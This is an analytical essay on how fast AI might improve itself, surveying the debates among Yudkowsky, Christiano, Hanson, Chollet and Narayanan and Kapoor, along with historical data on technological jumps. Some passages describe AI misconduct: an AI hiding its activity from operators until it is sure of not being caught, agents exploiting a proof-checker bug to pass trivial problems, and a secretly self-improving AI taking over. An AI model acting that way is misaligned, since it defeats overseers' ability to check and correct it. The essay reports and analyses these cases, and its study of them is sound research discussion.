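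Christiano made the same point in September 2021, when he and Yudkowsky argued over the essay in an online chat. He said AI should overtake people when it is roughly as fast as they are, and asked why that would happen only once AI can double its ability in ten seconds instead of a year. He compared this to human culture, which he said overtook biological evolution when the two were moving at the same speed.

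The toy model assumes that improvements get harder to find exactly as fast as AI gets better at finding them, which corresponds to returns to research effort of 1. Christiano expected faster progress. He suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Unless something slowed this pattern, the field's speed would grow without limit within about a year, but it would still rise without a jump.

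Yudkowsky returned to the example of the nuclear reactor and objected that feedback loops don't change smoothly near a threshold. A *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001 lead to hugely different outputs. This is true, but the difference takes many rounds to show. Suppose people add one unit of improvement per round, and each round also multiplies everything gained so far by *k*.

| Rounds | Total with *k* = 0.999 | Total with *k* = 1.001 |
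|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

If each round took three months, the first hundred would take 25 years, and even then an observer could barely tell the two cases apart. A loop that only just passes the threshold is therefore slow. An abrupt takeoff requires either that *k* rise well above 1 within a few rounds or that the rounds be very short.

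Yudkowsky thought the change would be very quick. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant on the timescale of evolution. He guessed that AI might cross the equivalent gap in a month, or even an hour. The comparison shows that a fast process can cross the gap almost instantly on the timescale of a slower one. But the slower process here is human AI research, and Christiano claimed that AI would start speeding up that research long before it left people behind.

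### Whether a weaker version is any use

Yudkowsky's main reply was that a weaker version of a technology can exist without being much use. There were prototypes before the Wright brothers' Flyer, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. DeepMind's first AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. So someone looking back can always find a precursor, but it may have made no difference at the time.

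He also argued that an AI's behaviour can change abruptly even when its abilities improve gradually. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, because they would catch it. A slightly more capable AI that is certain it can hide everything has no such reason.

Christiano answered that the key question is when people build the first version. If they build it before it can have a very large effect, it becomes more useful as they improve it. His example was Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, which he considered impressive as a demonstration but still nearly useless. He predicted that "crappy coding assistants" would give way to slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

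That prediction has held up well. AI systems came to write most of AI companies' code through many versions that people found worth using, so at least for coding, the weaker versions were nothing like Yudkowsky's flightless prototypes. Coding is better evidence than most skills because it contributes most directly to AI research. It doesn't rule out a later threshold, for instance when AI no longer needs people to choose which experiments to run.

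Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about Go. Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go-playing ability. Christiano thought progress would look regular if plotted against research spending, because lone programmers had given way to a large DeepMind team, though he admitted he hadn't checked. He thought that sudden gains are easiest in fields where nobody has spent much, and that by the time AI could transform the world, any one company would be competing with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars.

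Christiano did describe one way to get a sudden takeoff. If people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then suddenly started, all the unused ability would take effect at once. A smooth takeoff therefore depends on people putting each system to work as soon as it is useful.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky kept looking for evidence in new results. By their account, Yudkowsky mentioned one in October 2021 that he counted as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later he said that EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, falsified Christiano's view. Such results settle little unless both sides have said beforehand what they expect, so the two looked for something to forecast.

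Christiano and Yudkowsky chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model took two exams of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

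The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had left the deadline somewhat unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given it a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano thought it reasonable to move less, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. One commenter believed that most people working on deep learning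 would have given a gold medal an even higher chance than 16%.

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that the speed of takeoff depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on models improving smoothly as they grow. But he said it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extrapolate. The result therefore counts against Christiano's intuitions about mathematics and, by his own account, his confidence in a smooth takeoff, but it barely affects the argument about competition and investment.

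AI's later progress in mathematics may matter more. In 2021 Christiano had expected AI to "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". An AI system reached silver-medal standard at the IMO in July 2024, and gold followed a year later. By November 2026 AI systems had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, and solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), includes both among its examples. AI went from the level of a very good school student to solving open research problems in under two and a half years. That progress was fast but not sudden, and anyone following the results could see the intermediate stages.

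### Growth figures as a warning

Yudkowsky never accepted world output as the measure to watch. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He argued that regulators and bureaucracies already limit how fast new technology changes the economy, so designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up its arrival.

Even without those obstacles, output may give little warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers an AI that is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. While AI output is small, even very rapid growth in it hardly affects the total. Suppose people produce a constant 100 units a year, and AI output starts at 0.1 units and grows tenfold each year.

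| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 110 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

AI output follows a steady trend here, yet the takeoff fails Christiano's test because world output starts its first one-year doubling before it has finished a four-year one. In this simple model, a takeoff counts as fast if AI output grows more than roughly threefold a year, and as slow otherwise. The test therefore measures speed as much as smoothness, and failing it would not prove that a jump had occurred.

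Growth of threefold a year is not extreme for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which multiply to about 11. Nobody knows how effective compute translates into economic output, and output could easily grow much more slowly.

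Christiano's forecast is also less likely to hold if AI transforms the economy soon. For world output to double during 2031, for example, it would first have to double over the four years starting in January 2027, which means growing by 19% a year. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by 2031 has to expect either an extraordinary boom almost at once or a takeoff that doesn't fit the forecast. Christiano said in 2021 that if everything changed as early as 2025, some important assumptions behind the forecast would have failed.

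The researcher Tom Davidson built a more detailed model in 2023, which ties what AI can do to the effective compute used to train it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives its main prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do 100%, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The article compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

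Events have tested only part of this forecast. Effective compute, the input to the model, has kept growing fast. But the three years start only when AI can do a fifth of all work by value, and it is hard to say whether that has happened. AI can write most of an AI company's code, but code is a small part of the world's work, and being able to do a job is different from being given it. If the three years started at the end of 2026, AI could do every job by the end of 2029 and would be far beyond people during 2030. That would leave barely enough time for Christiano's four-year doubling, even though Davidson's model has no jump.

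### Many loops at once

The toy model has a single AI workforce improving a single technology. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described recursive improvement spread over many separate AI services. Developers can automate each task in AI research, such as collecting data or designing, training and testing networks, with a different service, and better results from one help them improve the others. The technology as a whole then improves recursively, although no service rewrites itself. Progress would tend to be smooth, because the services improve at different times and none accounts for much of the total.

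Developers have so far mostly built general models and given them many jobs, so one better model can improve many parts of the research at once. That makes larger steps possible than in Drexler's picture, but the work is still spread across many systems, companies and human researchers.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI can help to improve AI, and compare each to a process in human history:

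- AI systems can write better code and design better chips, which is like changing the genes. Developers can do this far faster than evolution could.
- They can produce proofs, software tools and data for later systems to use or learn from, as people do through culture. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same.
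- They can divide up work among specialists and use the resources they save to support more specialists, as human societies did when some people no longer had to farm.

Weak versions of some of these loops already exist, including automated searches for better network designs. Better algorithms, more compute and larger groups of AI systems could also raise AI's abilities at the same time, and progress on one can help the others. If so, progress could be very fast without a decisive invention. Genewein and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps expect a series of transformations across science and technology rather than one big step when AI reaches human level. They add that self-improvement could also fizzle out, and that there is no past data for forecasting it.

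Falling costs could change a lot even if the most capable systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only a few companies can now afford would spread to almost everyone.

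A loop made of many AI systems also needs a way to check whether its latest change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and it gets harder once AI is better than the people checking its work. They describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon did the same. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. A similar flaw in a self-improvement loop could make progress appear rapid while the research got no better.

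## The case that AI will develop like other technologies

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to speed up its own development as no earlier technology has, and argued mostly about how smoothly this would happen. Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought technology has always sped up its own development. A lathe, for example, can cut the parts for a better lathe. In posts that he and Yudkowsky later republished, Hanson described cycles in which one type of tool helps people improve a second, the second helps with a third, and the third helps with the first. When the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, all of them can improve very quickly. These bursts usually run out, and by Hanson's count no more than three in history were large and lasting enough to change how fast the world economy grows.

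### UberTool

Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist looking at a business plan from a company named UberTool. The company has found tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to spend millions on them, use each improved version to make its own toolmakers more productive, and keep the main improvements secret. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will reveal itself and, in effect, take over the world. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing, but Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that the company had even a tiny chance.

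A small team would be following much the same plan if its AI secretly improved itself until it could take over, and Hanson asked why anyone should find that version more believable.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Engelbart's team. In 1962, Engelbart knew in some detail what the team's tools would look like. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals video conferencing, email and hypertext (the linked text that the web uses). Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

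According to AI Impacts, Hanson thinks that most innovation, including in AI, consists of many small advances, and that AI is therefore unlikely to reach human level without much warning.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the leading firm gets ahead of its competitors. Its lead will be larger if a few design choices matter more than many small ones, or if winning one round helps it win the next. Its lead will be smaller if firms depend on one another for parts, share technical standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but no farmer or factory owner ever gained such an advantage. He thought this was mainly because information had become much harder to keep secret.

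Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added, among other things, his point about how quickly output becomes input. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AI would have more of a cumulative advantage than a team of human toolmakers.

AI companies have so far behaved more like the firms in Hanson's market than like UberTool. They sell their models to the public and use many of the same published methods. But they may be getting more secretive about automated research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from an outside assessment of how much AI speeds up its work, supposedly because that evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques.

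Hanson's point about small insights is also weaker for AI than for Engelbart. A company that can run the equivalent of millions of researchers might produce thousands of small insights without an outside community. But it would still lack users, who discover a tool's weaknesses by trying to do their own work with it.

### Why chips and compilers did not run away

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can run it on its own source code. If it makes programs 30% faster, the new compiler will do its job 30% faster. Repeating the process achieves nothing, because the new compiler applies the same optimisations and produces the same instructions, so any further gain depends on somebody thinking of a new optimisation. The developers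 of GCC, a widely used compiler, use this as a test. They have the compiler build itself repeatedly, and if the last two copies differ, something has gone wrong.

In 2008, Yudkowsky used the example of a compiler that optimizes its own code to explain what a runaway loop needs. The compiler gets faster, but it doesn't get better at finding ways to make programs faster. People find those, and the compiler doesn't improve their ability to do so.

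The loop in chip design is longer. Engineers use software to arrange and check the transistors on a new chip, and that software runs faster on each generation of chips. But the next chip usually has more transistors, which uses up some of the extra speed. Engineers also have to decide what the chip should do, and a factory has to make it. Suppose waiting for computers takes up a fifth of the time between one generation and the next. Computers twice as fast would cut the total time by a tenth, and infinitely fast ones by a fifth. Gains of that size can help sustain progress but can't make it explode.

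Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get. The table below assumes that AI does its share of the research a hundred times as fast as people would, and that people do the rest at their usual speed.

| AI's share of the work | Speed of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
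| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

This is also the best reply to Hanson, since people did most of the work in past loops, which therefore stayed in the upper rows. If people's share of AI research falls towards zero, most of the speed-up will come at the end, and the history of lathes and compilers will be a poor guide to it. Both sides should expect decades of modest effects before then.

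People's share has been falling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and by 2025 had agents that could write and edit whole files. But this might not matter much yet, because the table shows that raising AI's share from 20% to 50% less than doubles the speed of the research.

### Whether intelligence can improve by itself

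François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software library Keras, went further than Hanson and argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his view, a mind's abilities depend on its body, its upbringing and the culture around it. Children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Most human intelligence is now in books, tools and institutions, he argued, so only civilisation as a whole could build a superhuman AI. That AI would contribute to civilisation as people do and, like any one person, could not build a better AI by itself.

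Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his own institute, MIRI. Part of the dispute concerns the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Chollet concluded from it that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is far more orderly than a random selection of possible problems.

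His example was a coin with an unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, a rule named after the mathematician Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for instance, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about two-thirds. Someone who knew from the start that a coin lands heads 73% of the time would predict it better at first. After a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does almost as well, and it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails. So some methods are more general than others in a world where the past resembles the future. The theorem doesn't establish how general a method can become.

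Chollet also pointed out that people with extraordinarily high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all nearly the same, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what a much larger or faster mind could do. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would have concluded that nothing like them could ever reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample to the argument from culture was AlphaGo Zero. A whole civilisation had built up human knowledge of Go through teachers, rivals and records of old games. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself. This disproves the general claim that one system can't outdo what a civilisation has built up. But Go has exact rules, and a computer can tell who has won. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper's remark that every improvement loop is a claim that "some signal can substitute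 for human judgment". Go has such a signal, and so does mathematics when software can check the proofs. It is much harder to find a signal that shows which research idea deserves a year's work.

Salvaggio adds that the AI agents in a swarm are usually copies with the same training. Without a new source of ideas, the copies may converge on the same approach and keep reinforcing it.

Chollet claimed that human brains had never been much of a bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, with ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. He guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times as fast would make progress at most five times as fast. He offered no data for either figure, and AI research now relies much more on huge training runs than it did in 2017. Even so, faster thinking would very likely make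 some difference.

Chollet's last argument was that positive feedback is common, as when robots build better robots or investors reinvest their profits. But obstacles always slow the process, he said, so progress ends up linear or levels off. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially and that some feedback loops, such as those in nuclear weapons, are much faster than others. He broadly accepted Chollet's observation that physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before, but blamed bureaucracy. Chollet seems to be wrong that progress ends up linear. However, economic growth of 3% a year is far from an explosion, so the growth record doesn't support Yudkowsky's side either.

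The science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a simpler objection in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*. He imagines a person with an IQ of 300 who works out how to raise someone else's from 300 to 350, and so on upwards. If intelligence worked like this, some of the many people with IQs of 130 or 160 should already have managed the easier task of raising another person's from 70 to 100, but none has. He thinks, like critics of Anselm's argument for the existence of God, that defining something doesn't show that it could exist. He doesn't claim to have proved an intelligence explosion impossible.

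Chiang is right that Good's definition proves very little. The comparison with IQ is less convincing, because people can't take a brain apart, change its design and train it again. AI engineers do roughly that whenever they develop a new model, and the results have repeatedly improved. The easy cases that Chiang couldn't find in people are therefore common in AI. He could fairly answer that large numbers of people made those improvements with the help of computers. He expects this kind of "technological explosion", in which innovation keeps speeding up because billions of people have better tools.

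### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most influential recent version of this case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but still count as normal technologies in the essay's sense. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning the methods into products, and getting people to use the products. Each happens at its own pace, and AI's effects depend on all three, so they expect large economic and social changes to take decades even if the methods improve very quickly.

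Electricity is the main precedent for this view. The conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes factories in which one huge steam engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners tried replacing steam power with electricity and changing nothing else, which didn't work. They benefited only after they realised that they could send power wherever they needed it, and reorganised their factories around the assembly line. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers, and the whole process took 40 years.

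Narayanan says each new generation of programming tools since machine code made programmers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of software jobs has grown about 10,000-fold, because people wanted far more software once it was cheaper. He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it.

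Anthropic announced in May 2026 that its Claude models had written 80% of the code it added to its products and systems. If coding is a third of the job, as estimated above, then 80% of it is a little over a quarter of the job, and by Amdahl's law the whole job would get at most about 36% faster. AI probably helps with some of the other work too, so the real effect may be larger. But a company can automate most of its coding long before it automates most of its work.

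Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, disagrees with them about how quickly people will adopt AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and says this mostly happened without hospitals' involvement.

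AI companies are the first users of AI. They face little regulation, know their own models well and can put a new one to work at once. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would therefore barely slow the self-improvement loop. I find no good answer to this in the history of electricity, since power companies didn't need electrified factories to invent better generators.

The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop but took over two decades because companies couldn't safely let cars that drove badly practise on public roads. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If future AI systems can learn as much from as little experience, the delay will shrink. AI has yet to demonstrate this ability,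 though nobody has shown that it's impossible.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor now grant

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that self-improvement might speed up AI methods without limit, but they thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely because AI developers already relied heavily on AI. They also doubted that more research would bring proportionally more progress, since researchers in crowded fields tend to stick with established ideas.

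Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that even unlimited progress in methods would leave most obstacles in place. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Clinical trials, for example, often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

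Narayanan concedes more in his 2026 keynote. He says that companies can achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, and that the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" something like it causes a break with the past. But he thinks the term covers very different achievements. One is having a model suggest small changes, test them automatically and keep the ones that work, as older software such as AutoML already did. Another is replacing the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into AI, and he doesn't think even that would automatically lead to superintelligence.

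Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, while people and organisations set the pace of its effects. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. They want to know, for example, how to make slow clinical trials faster. They take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, and report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. The open-ended tasks included research projects on which expert reviewers rejected AI agents' papers.

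Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. That already looks dated, since AI systems had solved open mathematical problems by November, although mathematics is an easier case because proofs can be checked. The argument about outside limits also applies better to AI's benefits than to its dangers, because a new drug has to go through trials, while an AI agent can break into a company's computers without waiting for approval.

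### What would change each side's mind

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy such systems within a decade, and say they are more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. The three contributors from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so it should be clear by the late 2030s which side was wrong.

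Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. That prediction now looks too cautious, at least in mathematics.

Other evidence could come sooner. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that AI progress should speed up dramatically if the obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to remove. They would have reason to change their view if agents soon began to pass tests of open-ended research, and if a self-improvement loop that had so far made models faster and cheaper also gave them better judgement. Hanson would have to reconsider if one company automated its research and then left behind rivals that had always kept up.

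Those who think AI is different in kind would have to change their minds if AI took over nearly all the research at a leading company and the pace of progress hardly changed over the next few generations of AI. This could happen if each solved problem exposed another. Kapoor and Narayanan note that few people saw electricity supply as a bottleneck for AI until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

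If people keep doing about a tenth of the research for years, progress could become several times faster without exploding, and each side could claim to have been right. If their share keeps falling, the clearest evidence will arrive late, because going from 90% to full automation brings a larger speed-up than all the earlier automation. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, observes that people have usually waited for concrete examples before working out how to control something, and that nobody in the year 1000 could have planned usefully for cars. Late evidence would be a problem for his advice about control, because waiting works only if the examples appear early enough to learn from.

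## Do technologies jump ahead of trend, and would AI?

If AI's abilities leapt far ahead of trend in a single step, people would have no early examples to learn from. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) offers some evidence on how often technologies make such jumps, based on historical cases that AI Impacts collected over several years.

### How AI Impacts measured jumps

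The researchers started with inventions that people think of as breakthroughs, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they looked for a measure with historical records (in this case, how many pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day) and decided whether its past growth looked linear or exponential. They then compared each new record with the past trend. The size of a discontinuity, in years, is

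(progress made ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new machine now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in this way. Some were so short or noisy that a point far above the trend meant little, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from the past.

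| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Trends with at least one clear jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Number of clear jumps | 20 | 14 |

Ten events produced all 14 clear jumps of more than a century ahead of trend. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile.

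Nuclear weapons caused one of the largest jumps ahead of trend. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of explosive rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 in 1945. Grace (2015) had calculated that the jump was more than eleven doublings at once, after fewer than two in the previous 1,100 years. AI Impacts estimates that it equaled about 7,000 years of progress.

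The bomb did not make explosions cheaper, though. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the 1920 price of TNT at about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars. The same energy from a bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including a share of the development costs. These figures are rough, but they show no sign of a jump in value for money.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the trend in the speed of crossing the ocean with a military payload. Ships had always held the record, and planes had been getting faster for 16 years without affecting it, because none could fly the 1,600 miles. The first plane that could made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of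 the trend for ships. So a technology that improves steadily in one respect, such as speed, can still cause a jump when it passes a threshold in another, such as range.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that fits the faster-than-exponential growth up to then. People who already expect AI progress to accelerate will therefore see fewer jumps in the same results than people who extend a steady trend.

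### What the base rate can and cannot tell us

In AI Impacts' study of technological trends, each trend had on average about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at its earlier rate. Such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the study. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figures for similar technologies in general are probably lower. Because such jumps are rare, anyone who expects one from AI needs a reason specific to AI.

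We can't tell from the base rate whether there is a reason to expect AI to jump ahead of trend. None of the 38 trends involved a technology that took over its own research, so an average across ships, guns and bridges is weak evidence of what happens when one does. A smooth record also doesn't rule out a sudden jump. Explosives improved slowly for a thousand years, with no sign of nuclear fission, which physicists discovered in 1938.

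The 16 trends that tracked features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's argument that competition smooths progress in whatever people are paying for. The price of the early atomic bombs fits it too. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, had no jump of more than ten years' progress, although the image-recognition contest had only two earlier years of results to compare with.

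### Apes and humans

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be an exception to the usual gradual progress of technology. The group found none of them convincing but considered the question open. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) added that many people who had thought about it disagreed, "so I am probably missing things".

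One of these arguments is that a modest change in AI could have a huge effect, as the modest differences between chimpanzee and human brains did. Christiano replied that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined that reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The reply assumes that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and that evolution missed them because it wasn't selecting for culture. Ngo gave this about a 50% chance of being true. Alternatively, culture may be nearly useless until an animal's other skills are good enough. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about ten rounds of copying on average. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. A steady improvement in copying could therefore suddenly make culture valuable, even if evolution had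 been selecting for it all along.

The reply also depends on developers continuing to find every simple change that makes AI much more useful. Ngo put the chance of that at only 30%, and pointed out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after the influential book *Perceptrons* criticised them. Developers also produce most of a model's abilities indirectly, by choosing what to train it on and hoping the abilities they want will follow, so they may overlook some for the same reasons evolution did. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

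AI Impacts suggests that humans may owe their success more to language and cooperation than to much better individual brains. That would weaken the comparison considerably, because AI systems start out with most of what people have written.

### A missing insight

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a jump that doesn't depend on self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that today's large language models lack. He points to the human brain as evidence. Its outer layer, the cortex, seems to use more or less the same learning method throughout, and the instructions for building a brain fit into a rather small genome. Yet people have learned to farm, do physics and run companies without needing a new brain design for each.

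Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive version of this method to superintelligence will take researchers between 0 and 30 person-years of work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same step takes millions of person-years of research. He also thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train such a system to human level. A small group could then overtake the largest companies before anyone outside the group noticed.

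The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in very profitable technologies, but mentions Bitcoin and suitcases with wheels as ideas that could have come much earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI, after more than 160 years. The long delay supports his point that very capable people can miss an idea for a long time. But AI's role in the proof makes it harder to believe his claim that language models will be no more important in the search for a new kind of AI than earlier research tools such as Google.

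AI Impacts responds to arguments of this type that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused jumps. The brain is proof that a very efficient way of learning exists, but we can't infer from it how much work it would take to make a computer learn that way, and the figure of 30 person-years is a guess. The jump would also be smaller if the discovery came late, because ordinary AI systems would have improved in the meantime.

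However, steady progress in language models is not much evidence against Byrnes, because he is talking about a different technology. That technology could improve without showing up in the trend until it was good enough to compete, as planes improved while ships still held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing.

### Removing the last human step

AI may also have its own threshold, the point where it can work without people. To replace a person completely, a machine has to be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will probably be far better than people at most parts. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. By the time they are safe enough to use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing cyclists, so cycling would suddenly become safer.

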